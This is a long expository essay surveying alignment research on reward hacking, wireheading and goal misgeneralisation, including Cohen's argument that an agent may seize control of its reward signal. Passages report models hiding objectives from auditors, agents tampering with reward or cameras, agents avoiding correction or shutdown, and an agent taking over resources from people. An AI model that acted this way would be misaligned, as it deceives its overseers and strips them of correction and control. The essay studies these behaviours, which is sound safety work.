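| 3 | 0.60 | 0.3% | 0.60 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 9.5% | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 63% | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

More search always helps when the errors are ordinary, though by less and less. If there are fooling plans, more search helps at first but eventually eliminates the whole benefit, even as the winning plan's rating keeps rising. These figures are based on plans drawn at random. An actor that deliberately looked for fooling plans would reach the result in the bottom row after considering far fewer plans.

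### Reward-model overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured a similar rise and fall in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring the true quality of a great many answers would have taken too many human ratings, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They used its labels on pairs of answers to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy, by either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and checked the results with the gold model.

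The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and eventually fell. Gao and colleagues plotted the scores against d, the square root of a standard measure of how far the model's answers had moved from where they started. For best-of-n sampling, the change in the gold score fitted the formula

R(d) = d (α − βd)

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The formula gives a peak at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has disappeared. For reinforcement learning, a similar formula fitted, with the logarithm of d in place of the second d. Larger proxies and more training labels gave better gold scores.

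Developers often retrain the reward model on the policy's latest answers and then optimise the policy again. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied this repeated reinforcement learning from human feedback, again with a simulated judge in place of people. Overoptimisation tended to decrease with each round as the reward models came closer to the judge's preferences, but so did the gains in quality. Restarting from the original policy each round was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that started a round in other ways often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation.

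So overoptimisation depends on how accurate the grader remains on the answers it has to judge, and retraining can help. However, both experiments used a model as the final judge, so they cannot reveal errors that people share with that model.

The reinforcement learning results also complicate Turner's contrast. The policy that Gao and colleagues trained need not have wanted a high score or known that a reward model existed. The training algorithm still selected for the reward model's errors, because it searched for weights that scored well. A faulty grader can therefore shape the habits or values that training produces, even in agents that don't want high ratings.

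### Is it easier to instil the right values?

In reply to Turner, Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that an agent which searches for high ratings will exploit whatever errors it can find in the grader. But he thinks Turner's comparison is unequal, because it sets a flawed grader against a boy whose values are already right. Every capable system carries out plans that some process has strongly selected. An agent with a flawed grader will trick it, but an agent with the wrong values will pursue those, so anyone who prefers one design has to show that its problem is smaller.

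Shah imagines a third boy, whose mother almost succeeds. He values doing challenging things that require hard work, so he enrols in increasingly hard courses and his grades fall. Training a diamond-making AI could go wrong in the same way. If its developers mistake a picture of diamonds for real ones and reward the agent, they strengthen its tendency to produce pictures. If they reward it while it is thinking about pretty, transparent stones, it may later fill the universe with clear quartz. These agents would fail to make diamonds even though they aren't trying to deceive a grader.

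Turner pointed out that realistic agents consider only a few plans, and that he seldom considers more than three. Shah replies that this adds no safety unless we know how the agent came up with those plans, since they are presumably not random. Picking the best of three random plans involves little selection, but if a network proposes three plans after training on a million scored attempts, most of the selection happened before the agent began to choose, and all three may share an error that the training rewarded.

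Shah also thinks that graders could be much stronger than Turner assumes. A grader only has to be good enough that the agent cannot find and exploit its errors. It could examine the finished plan, the reasoning that produced it, and even the agent's whole training history. Turner's preferred agent would not need such a grader after training, but Shah argues that its developers would need much the same ability to evaluate it during training, or they would reward the picture of diamonds.

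Instilled values appear to have the advantage that developers have to judge the agent well only during training. A grader would have to cope with every plan the agent produced afterwards, even as the agent became more intelligent. Shah is not convinced that growing intelligence is safe for either kind of agent. He suspects that several people would carelessly destroy themselves if they could edit their own brains. An agent with good values would have to foresee such dangers, and a good grader could likewise reject plans that made the agent smarter without improving the grader to match.

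Turner answers that values do not need to be perfect. He describes a value as an influence on decisions in certain situations, and says someone can love their mother without a flawless definition of love. He also argues that an agent that wants diamonds will try to avoid fooling itself about them, whereas an agent that wants ratings will welcome any error that raises its rating. Shah agrees that an agent's values can be imperfect in harmless ways, for example by lacking one habit that would help it find more diamonds. He worries about an agent that values the wrong thing, because it will use all its intelligence to pursue that thing.

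He adds that an agent that really values diamonds faces a version of the grader's problem. It might find a cheaper process that leaves impurities in its diamonds, and would then have to decide how impure a diamond can be. When it searches for cheaper diamonds, it is partly searching for things it would wrongly count as diamonds.

Using a grader may help when people don't know exactly what they want, which is often the case. Developers who instil a value must choose what to reward in training, but a grader can give high scores to plans that help people work out what they prefer. Shah does not recommend trying to build a grader optimiser. He expects most AI systems in the near to medium term to have direct goals, even if developers use elaborate graders to train them. He concludes that it remains unclear which design is safer, and that research on better oversight is useful for both.

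Turner's argument is strongest for a planner that can examine a fixed grader in detail and search a huge range of plans. It does not establish that instilling values is easier, because his example of the boy assumes the mother has already instilled them. Shah's comparison still leaves one difference between the two approaches. An agent with the intended values would resist being misled about diamonds, while an agent with the intended desire for ratings would not, and would need a grader that it could not fool at any point while it ran.

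### A language model that pursues its grader's biases

Researchers at Anthropic built a language model with a motive much like that of the boy who wants high ratings (Marks, Treutlein, Bricken et al., 2025, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*). They invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even where it does not belong. They then continued a model's pretraining on synthetic documents that described these biases as research findings.

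Training so far had taught the model about the biases but had not particularly encouraged it to act on them. The researchers next trained it to exploit most of the biases, leaving out the rest. They also trained it not to reveal its objective when asked.

The finished model also exploited the held-back biases, although no training example had rewarded it for doing so. Separately learned habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, would not explain this. The model seems to have combined what it had learned from documents about these biases with a general tendency to do what reward models score highly. It could instead have learned to imitate any behaviour the documents described, regardless of how a reward model would score it. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter would have to change the model's beliefs about what graders prefer while keeping the described behaviours the same.

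The experiment shows that a language model can acquire such a motive and apply it beyond its training examples. Because the researchers created the motive on purpose, the experiment provides little evidence about how often ordinary training produces one, and it does not meet Turner's conditions for refuting his prediction about reward optimisers.

Marks and colleagues then asked four teams, who did not know the objective, to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams could study its weights and search its training data, and all three identified the objective within three days. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. The model had learned to conceal the objective when writing as the assistant, but in later tests, when the researchers had it write the user's side of a conversation, it sometimes revealed the biases it was exploiting.

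## Where the signal sits in an agent's model of the world

What a planner is trying to achieve depends on which part of its predictions it scores.

A tidying robot might have a camera, a world model and a reward program. The reward program turns each camera image into a number, from 0 for a filthy room to 1 for a spotless one. For any plan, the world model can predict the state of the room, the camera's images and the resulting rewards. In ordinary tidying all three improve together, so the robot could score plans by any of them and behave well.

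It could add up the rewards it expects to receive over the next m steps:

V(plan) = E[ r_1 + r_2 + … + r_m ]

E stands for the average over the futures that are possible under the world model. This is an observation-based goal, because the reward reaches the robot as one of its inputs. In the robot's model, the reward is one of the things that the robot's actions can change.

A robot with a state-based goal instead applies a utility function U to the predicted rooms, s_1 to s_m:

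V(plan) = E[ U(s_1) + U(s_2) + … + U(s_m) ]

Or the robot could score its predictions with the reward function it has now:

V(plan) = E[ R_now(s_1) + R_now(s_2) + … + R_now(s_m) ]

The robot then uses today's reward function to score even futures in which it has a different one. If the developers replace the function tomorrow, the robot will use the new one for any planning after that.

These goals diverge when the robot can interfere with its own equipment. Suppose tidying brings the room to 0.8 and anything else leaves it at 0.2. The table gives the average score per step for three plans. The last row is for a robot that applies today's reward function to predicted camera images instead of predicted rooms.

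| What the robot scores | Tidy the room | Tape a photo of a spotless room over the camera | Rewrite the reward program to return 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards it will receive | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Predicted rooms, using a fixed utility function | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Predicted rooms, using today's reward function | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Predicted images, using today's reward function | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |

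A robot that scores plans by the rewards it expects to receive can gain by rewriting its reward program or by taping a photo over its camera. If it instead applies its current reward function to the images it predicts, it gains nothing by rewriting the program but will still tape the photo over the camera. If it applies that function to the predicted state of the room, it has no motive to do either.

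### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) analyses agents that can alter their own inputs. The agents are idealised planners like AIXI, and each has a "delusion box" between the environment and its senses. At every step the agent gives the box a program d to run. If the environment outputs o, the agent observes d(o).

An agent that maximises reward will program the box to replace every reward with 1, the maximum. It doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability that it does, and r̄ the average reward for behaving normally when there is a box. Using the box is worth at least P × 1 per step. Behaving normally is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, even if a world without a box always pays the maximum. The agent will therefore use the box by the time that

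P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If normal behaviour earns 0.6, the threshold is 71 per cent. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become this confident.

Giving the agent a goal instead of a reward doesn't help if the designers define the goal by what the agent observes. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent gets utility when its observations match the goal, and more the sooner they match. It uses the delusion box whenever faking the observations is quicker than achieving the goal. Their prediction-seeking agent gets utility for correctly predicting its next observation, so it feeds itself a predictable sequence. Both agents blind themselves to the world, whereas a reward maximiser can alter its reward and leave the rest of its observations intact.

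Only a knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box. It seeks observations that rule out as many theories about its environment as possible, and it would learn little from a box that shows it the output of its own program. Ring and Orseau argue for these claims but do not fully prove them.

They also considered environments that can overwrite the agent's code. A reward maximiser with a delusion box gets full reward for as long as its code survives. In a simple case where the only alternative program sets every reward to zero, its best strategy is the same as that of an agent that aims only to preserve its own code. The reward maximiser may ignore its task, but it still has a reason to act on the world, which is to protect its code.

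### Learning the goal, or defining it in the model

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent that is uncertain about which utility function is right. *Value learners & wireheading* explains how such a value learner chooses. It has a rule for updating its beliefs about utility functions from its history of observations and actions, and it values an action by

V(action) = Σ_h P(h | action) Σ_U P(U | h) U(h)

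Here h is a possible future history, and P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right utility function, given that history. The essay's example is a drone that brings its owner a sandwich. The owner may be at home or at work, and the drone should update its utility function when it finds out which.

The drone may be able to fake evidence, even though it has no reward to fake. Suppose a correct delivery is worth 1 at home and 0.7 at work, where the sandwich arrives cold, and the owner is equally likely to be in either place. Finding out where the owner is and delivering there is worth 0.85 on average. But if the updating rule accepts any message saying the owner is at home, the drone can send itself such a message and expect a score of 1. A better rule would use the record of the drone's own actions in the history to ignore messages the drone had sent. The designers would have to write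 that rule and anticipate other ways to manufacture evidence.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, worked out when agents that learn values have a motive to influence which values they learn, and described an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, later studied agents that learn a reward function while acting on it. They call a learning process uninfluenceable if the agent's actions cannot change the process's expected result. The drone's rule is influenceable, because a forged message raises the expected probability of "home" from 50 per cent to 100 per cent.

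Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, responded to the delusion box with a state-based design. His agent first learns a model of its environment and then computes utility from the model:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h) U(h, z)

Here z is a possible history of the model's internal states, which can include things the agent never observes. Hibbard compares this to how he thinks about his dogs. He cannot see or hear them, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He wants them to be well and relies on his mental model to judge whether they are, so he has a reason to avoid delusions that would make the model wrong.

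He then works through a toy world with three on-off variables. The agent sees two of them and gets utility 1 whenever its action matches the third. The hidden variable always repeats the value that one of the visible variables had a step earlier, so an agent that keeps watching can always be right. The usual sequence has a 1 per cent chance of breaking at each step. If the agent replaced its observations with fake ones, it would miss these breaks, and its guesses would be right about 72 per cent of the time after 70 steps and 51 per cent after 350. The agent can predict this decline from its model, so it leaves the delusion box alone.

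Hibbard shows this by example but does not prove it for a broad class of agents. In a perfectly predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would not need to keep watching, though it would also gain nothing by faking its observations. His design also relies on the model being accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. Errors like that would endanger a planner whatever its goal. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that a learned model is always an approximation, so a utility function computed from it only approximates what the designers intended.

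A state-based goal does not by itself prevent self-delusion, because the agent's inputs are part of the world too. A utility function can assign high utility to the state in which the agent's reward signal is 1. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses such a function as a counterexample. An agent that maximises it gets the most utility by fixing its reward at 1. Hibbard's agent avoids this because its utility depends on something outside its own inputs.

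### The box and the camera

Hibbard's designers specify what the agent's utility refers to, but a reinforcement learner has to work out what its rewards refer to by observing them. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent may conclude that its rewards refer to the reward signal itself.

Cohen explains the argument in an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a magic box that always correctly displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1, so measuring the outcome is not the problem. A camera points at the box, and a program reads the number in the image and sends it to the agent as its reward.

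The agent can explain its rewards in two ways:

Box hypothesis: reward = the number that the box displays

Camera hypothesis: reward = the number that the camera sees

If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, the hypotheses fit all past data equally well, and more data of the same kind will not distinguish between them. The agent could do so by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

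Whether this test is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Let p be the probability it gives to the camera hypothesis, r̄ the reward it now earns per step, N the number of steps it plans for, and c the reward it gives up to run the test. If the camera hypothesis is true, the agent can collect 1 per step from then on, so the test pays when

p × (1 − r̄) × N > c

Suppose the agent earns 0.6 per step and gives up one step's reward to run the test. If it plans for 1,000 steps, it should run the test if p exceeds 0.15 per cent. If it plans for five steps, p must exceed 30 per cent. An agent that plans for a single step should never run the test.

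When the agent tests, it receives a reward of 1 while the box still shows 0.6, which refutes the box hypothesis. Connecting the reward program directly to the box would not solve the problem, because the agent could then interfere with the wire. Cohen and colleagues write that the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent".

The agent now has a reason to control what the camera sees, and the sheet of paper works only until someone removes it. Cohen expects a capable agent with a long horizon to stop people from interfering, and then to guard against more remote dangers such as comets. Its goal gives it no reason to save energy, so it will use more for even a tiny increase in the probability of keeping its reward. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarises the conclusion that such an agent would outcompete people for resources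 like energy and leave them none for growing food.

In the interview, Cohen bases the argument on five assumptions:

- The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
- It does not start out thinking the box hypothesis far more plausible than the camera hypothesis.
- It can test the hypotheses cheaply.
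- It is possible for the agent to secure lasting control of its reward.

Some of these assumptions fail for narrow systems, as Cohen acknowledges. A policy can do certain tasks well without reasoning about the source of its reward. For a chess program, the hypothesis "I get reward for winning" is much simpler than one about a computer on Earth that evaluates its games, and the program could hardly test the second hypothesis through its chess moves. But an agent that does varied work in the real world has to model cameras and computers anyway, so the camera hypothesis adds little complexity.

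One of the interviewers suggested teaching the agent the difference by putting paper in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that the resulting rewards do not count. Cohen replied that this would only make the camera hypothesis slightly more complicated. The hypothesis would become that reward is what the camera sees unless the developers have pressed the "does not count" button. He thought many such complications might eventually make an agent disregard the hypothesis, and said he would like to see research on this.

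An interviewer also asked why the agent would take over the world when it could more easily alter its own code. Cohen answered that people would soon shut down an agent that only set its reward to the maximum, so the agent would still need to control them. This answer works for an agent that cares about rewards in the distant future, but one with a short horizon might just alter its code.

A more basic objection is that the test's effect on an agent's behaviour depends on the goal the agent already has. Cohen and colleagues analyse an agent that learns about its goal from its observations, so it learns what to pursue when it discovers that the camera determines its reward. A robot whose goal is already a tidy room could run the same test and reach the same conclusion about the camera, yet have no reason to stop tidying. The argument is therefore strongest for planners designed to maximise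 reward, and it applies to a trained network only if training has given the network that goal.

Cohen has designed an agent that deliberately violates the planning assumption, and he thinks it could be safe. He and his colleagues also discuss myopia (planning only a short way ahead), risk aversion and imitating people, and they have concerns about each. Myopia would help because, by the calculation above, the test isn't worth running if N is small. But a myopic agent would also be poor at the long-term tasks for which people want reinforcement learning.

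### Causal diagrams of tampering

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) look for designs that remove the agent's motive to tamper, however capable it becomes. They use causal influence diagrams, in which squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantities it maximises and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing may causally affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

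The diagram for a reward-maximising robot contains these paths from its actions to its reward:

action → room → reward

action → reward function → reward

Designers want the robot to increase its reward only by changing the room. The agent can have a reason to influence a part of the system as a means to reward only if a path from a decision to a reward passes through that part, and even then it may not have one.

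An ordinary reinforcement learner maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t) over future steps t. S_t is the state at step t, and Θ_t stands for the settings of the reward function at that step. Planning with the current reward function changes this sum to

Σ_t R(S_t; Θ_k)

where k is the step at which the agent is planning. The agent cannot influence Θ_k, because those settings are already in place when it makes its decision. This removes the direct path from action to reward function to reward, and with it the motive to install a more generous reward function.

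But a longer path remains:

action → later reward function → later actions → later states → score under the current reward function

An agent that follows this path when planning will foresee that a new reward function would change how it acts later. It may therefore try to preserve its current reward function, including any mistakes in it.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds there, but the initial reward function mistakenly gives +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent crosses the user's square, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also switch the values itself by stepping on two other squares. The best strategy depends on the agent's design:

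| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it will receive | Sets both values to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its current reward function and foresees that a change would alter its later actions | Avoids the user and the switches, and gathers rocks |
| Uses its current reward function and ignores the effect of changes on its later actions | Leaves the switches alone, does not avoid the user, and gathers diamonds |
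| Tries to learn which reward function the user intends | Visits the user as soon as possible, then gathers diamonds |

The agent that ignores the effect of changes to its reward function plans as if its current one will govern everything it does later. It therefore has no reason to avoid correction, but also none to protect its reward function from accidents. Everitt and colleagues think the choice of design should depend on whether protection or correction matters more.

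An agent that tries to learn what the user intends can prepare for several possible corrections, but it might seek information in unwelcome ways, such as forcefully interrogating the user. If its designers gave it a poor model of how people express their wishes, it might also dismiss a genuine correction.

These results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people could inspect the reward function, the agent might want to change it to convince them that it would cooperate.

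Planning with the current reward function does not stop an agent from tampering with the function's input. In another version of the grid, the agent and the reward function see only four nearby squares, and the agent can add fake diamonds to this view. It gets the most reward by filling the view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area. An agent that shares a camera with its reward function has some reason not to tamper with the view, because it needs accurate information to plan. If the reward function has a separate camera, the agent can falsify that camera's input and still see accurately through its own.

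One solution, following Hibbard, is to make reward depend on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of on raw observations. The reward function must then match the way the world model represents those beliefs. Suppose the world model represents 90 per cent confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and an update changes this to (0.1, 0.9) without changing the belief. An unchanged reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that foresees this may resist improvements to its world model, much as the agent that gathers rocks resists correction. It has no such motive if it ignores how updates will affect its later actions.

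Everitt and colleagues conclude that, under reasonable assumptions, a combination of these designs removes the motive for both kinds of tampering. Developers would still have to specify a good reward function, and the analysis does not establish whether a trained network would adopt the objective in the diagram.

### The pointers problem

A robot that scores predicted rooms also needs a way to identify tidiness in its world model. Hibbard's agents begin with a specification, such as "John Smith is healthy", and look for something in the learned model that matches it. If they find nothing, they fail or keep learning in case a match appears later. Hibbard expected designers to know enough about the physical world to write specifications that work.

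John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, describes a deeper difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He argues that human values are a function of the latent variables in people's own models of the world. A latent variable is something that a model uses to explain observations but does not observe directly. The happiness of Hibbard's dogs is an example. If M_H is a person's model and z stands for its latent variables, the person judges a plan by

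E[ U(z) | plan, M_H ]

An AI has its own model of the world, which uses different variables, w. U takes z as its input, so the AI cannot apply U to w without a translation from w to z.

An exact translation may not exist. A patient in 1700 might have asked a doctor to balance his four humours. A modern doctor could not do this, because her model of the body includes hormones and bacteria but no humours. She could try to make him healthy instead, but she would be guessing what he would want if he knew that humours do not exist. A translation does exist for tidiness, but the AI may not have it, because a model can predict the position of every object in a room without representing whether the room is tidy.

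Aronowitz argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that the way people divide the world into possible states is part of the basis of their values, not just a reflection of them. A model that divides the world differently may therefore leave out distinctions those values depend on.

A similar tension arises in theories of human motivation. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx describes two demands on whatever plays the role of reward in people. It should be simple enough to correspond to innate signals, but it should also be what a person tries to achieve. An innate signal could plausibly respond to sweetness, but a wish for a friend's happiness requires a concept of the friend.

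More feedback does not always reveal which concept people have in mind. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior* (2025) assumes that people judge an AI's behaviour by the features they believe it has. Suppose two people rate the tidying robot without ever looking under the bed, and both always believe that nothing is hidden there. They give the robot identical ratings, even though one would hate hidden rubbish and the other wouldn't mind it. The paper describes the ambiguity that remains in such cases, and shows that it disappears if the model of people's beliefs is complete in a precise sense.

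*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* describes an extreme case in which the reward depends on the state of the world but the agent cannot observe the reward. Even if the agent knows exactly how its actions change the world, and none of those actions is irreversible, it may be unable to find out which of two reward functions is correct, because any observations it could make would be the same under both.

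Language models have an advantage over Hibbard's agents, which have to learn about the world from scratch. They have probably learned concepts close to ours from human text, including the concept of working code. But they have also learned about graders from it, and the model that Marks and colleagues trained acted on such knowledge. A system can therefore have the right concept and still pursue something close to it instead.

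## Which goals the feedback selects

Reward can favour one goal over another only if the two lead to different behaviour during training. For example, if all of the date-parsing agent's tests are correct, the agent earns the same reward whether it wants working code or wants to pass the tests. Training can therefore maximise the reward without determining which of the two the agent wants.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines the "training-compatible goal set" as all the goals that are consistent with the rewards in training. The paper assumes that an agent has learned one of these goals and then faces a new situation in which it can either shut down or avoid shutting down. It proves that, under these assumptions, the agent is likely to avoid shutdown.

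### How a small lead grows

If two goals earn equal reward, the one that was more common at the start may win. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prove this for a simplified model, in which a network's answers come from a mixture of fixed policies:

π_w(y|x) = w_1 π_1(y|x) + … + w_N π_N(y|x)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer, and w_i is the share of answers that come from policy i. Each share depends on its own parameter η_i and is proportional to e^(η_i). Training changes the parameters at the rate

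dη_i/dt = w_i (r_i − r̄)

where r_i is the average reward of policy i and r̄ is the average reward of the whole mixture. If policies 1 and 2 both earn the highest reward, r*, then the logarithm of the ratio between their shares changes at the rate

(w_1 − w_2)(r* − r̄)

As long as some worse policy remains in the mixture, r* is larger than r̄. The ratio therefore shifts towards whichever policy is already ahead, because the network uses, and so reinforces, that policy more often.

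Suppose that 15 per cent of a coding agent's attempts come from wanting working code, 5 per cent come from wanting to pass tests, and the remaining 80 per cent are incompetent. The first two kinds always succeed and the third always fails. By the time the incompetent share has fallen to 1 per cent, wanting working code accounts for 96.5 per cent of attempts and wanting to pass tests for 2.5 per cent. The ratio between them has grown from three to one to almost forty to one, although both motives earned the same rewards.

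Chance can also give one action an early lead. In simulations by Geodesic, two equally rewarded actions started out equally likely, and the first few samples often determined which one came to dominate. These results depend on how the models turn parameters into probabilities, and Geodesic leaves open whether other methods would give the same dynamics.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed experimentally that an agent can learn the wrong goal from correct rewards. In one experiment, they used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else earned reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers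 trained a network with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, then tested it on levels with the coin in random places.

The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its skills in the new levels and used them to pursue the wrong goal. If it had got stuck, that would have been a failure of capability.

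An agent running to the right will touch many coins by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of the levels where the coin was placed at random, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues found that agents became much more likely to pursue the coin when its position was random in just 2 per cent of training levels, and more randomisation increased this likelihood further. Rohin Shah and colleagues replicated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). They trained an agent with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level, and it then found coins anywhere.

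If an agent that ignores the coin still touches it in about 55 per cent of the random levels, which make up 2 per cent of all levels, it loses less than 1 per cent of the available reward. The loss shrinks as random levels become rarer. If they made up one level in 10,000, the agent would miss about one coin in 22,000 levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that pursuing the wrong goal remains almost optimal by the usual measure of average reward when situations that separate the two goals are rare enough.

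The paper proposes a different objective, which is to train a policy to minimise its largest expected regret. A policy's regret in a situation is the difference between the best possible reward there and the reward it gets. An agent that ignores coins has a regret of about 4.5 points in the random levels, and that regret doesn't shrink when those levels become rarer. The paper proves that policies close to optimal under this objective do not misgeneralise in this way. Developers would still need training situations in which the goals diverge, and a reward that is correct in those situations.

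In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent had to find cheese in a maze, and the cheese was always somewhere in a region around the top right corner. The agent kept relying partly on location until the region was quite large, even though the corner was already an unreliable guide in smaller regions. An incorrect goal can therefore persist for a while despite some variety in training, even when pursuing the intended goal would earn more reward.

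The CoinRun network also had a critic, the part that predicts reward during training. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. The critic seems to have learned to value the wall, while the policy learned to move right, so the critic's estimates would have been a poor guide to what the agent pursued.

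In a different game, the agent earned reward for opening chests and needed a key for each one. It trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When keys outnumbered chests, it still went out of its way to collect keys it could not use. The agent had come to pursue keys, which had been useful only as a means to reward.

### Predicting goals from a training history

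Langosco and colleagues showed that agents can learn unintended goals, but not which ones they tend to learn. Brown and Young (2026) studied this question more systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to reach objects, such as a red cross or a black ring, in small mazes. Twelve agents had a single goal object, and 96 others trained first on one object and then on another. They then put every agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 possible pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

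The agents' choices between two objects were mostly consistent, even though training never taught them how to choose. Using a single score per object for each agent, it was possible to predict which of two objects the agent would reach more often in 90 per cent of the pairs not used to fit the scores.

Shape influenced these preferences more than colour did, and crosses had the most influence. Neural networks don't always favour shape, however. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it usually went by colour and chose the gem.

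The order of training also mattered. The agent kept its preferences from the first stage through the second, even for features the second goal lacked. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new ones. For example, an agent that trained on a red cross and then a black cross should end up valuing crosses strongly and blackness only weakly. Training on the same two objects in the opposite order could produce quite different preferences.

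Brown and Young could predict many of these preferences with a simple model of how much an agent values each feature and how training changes those values. Their agents are far simpler than language models, which could learn to pursue many more features. But the experiment shows that what an agent learns to pursue can depend on its whole training history, even if it performs well on its latest task.

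Barzdukas and colleagues produced a failure of this kind in a small language model. They fine-tuned it to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answered correctly if the prompt had the label A and refused if it had the label B, while "Bob" did the reverse. At first the model played each character about half the time. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions with label A only, and the model almost always played Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on questions with label A and fell from 40 per cent to zero on the same questions with label B.

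The training selected a character that answered the questions under one label, and that character also refused to answer them under the other. The model still had the ability to answer them. The researchers deliberately built both characters into the model, so the experiment cannot show how often ordinary training produces such failures.

### Does selection for reward produce agents that want reward?

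Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, yet few people try to have as many descendants as possible. They care about things such as food and love, which used to go along with reproductive success. Turner uses this as a counterexample to his critics' argument that, because training selects for high reward, enough of it should produce an agent that wants reward. Langosco and colleagues suggest that substitutes of this kind are often simpler to pursue and give more frequent feedback. A person eats several times a day but has few children. Langosco and colleagues also cite earlier research in which agents with limited experience or computing power often earned more of the true reward when researchers trained them to maximise a substitute.

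Turner also points out that training selects just as strongly for anything that regularly accompanies reward. In CoinRun, touching the coin, reaching the end of the level and receiving the reward all happened together. If selection for reward proved that the agent wants reward, the same reasoning would prove that it wants to reach the end of the level.

The evolutionary analogy is weaker for language models. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so they had no desire for it that natural selection could strengthen. A language model learns about graders and rewards from text before reinforcement learning begins. Turner's second point also holds only if reward and the things that usually accompany it always occur together during training. When a test is faulty, passing the tests is no longer the same as writing working code, and selection can favour one over the other.

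### The behavioural selection model

Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioural selection model, published in December 2025, is a way to work out which motives training favours. It starts with cognitive patterns, which are computations in the network that affect its actions. A pattern might be a narrow habit, such as closing every bracket, or a motive, such as choosing whatever seems likely to earn reward.

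A pattern has influence to the extent that the AI would have acted differently without it. A pattern that changes many decisions across many situations has more influence than one that only affects how the AI handles dates written with slashes. A pattern is selected when it gains influence, and it is fit if the actions it causes tend to give it influence over the AI's behaviour in deployment, when people use the AI for real work.

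Mallen and Shlegeris represent the selection process as a causal graph. For a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score, it includes these paths:

actions → tests passed → reward → influence in deployment → long-term effects

actions → reward model's score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term effects

To estimate a pattern's fitness, one works out which actions it would choose in training, then traces their effects to see how much they increase its influence in deployment. For many motives, the answer is clear without listing the actions. For example, a competent agent that wants reward will find some way to get it, and the reward will strengthen the motive.

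Under this model, three kinds of motive can be maximally fit. Fitness-seekers want to be selected, or want something that closely causes selection, such as reward. Schemers have some other long-term goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and try to score well in training to gain influence in deployment that would help them achieve it. Kludges are mixtures of narrower drives that together produce high-scoring behaviour. A coding agent might have one drive to pass tests and another to write in a style that the reward model scores highly.

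The drives in a kludge must have the right relative strengths. Suppose a longer function gains half a point for style but is so slow that it fails a test worth one point. An agent whose drive for style is too strong will submit the longer function and lose half a point overall. Training would weaken that drive until the agent submitted the shorter function.

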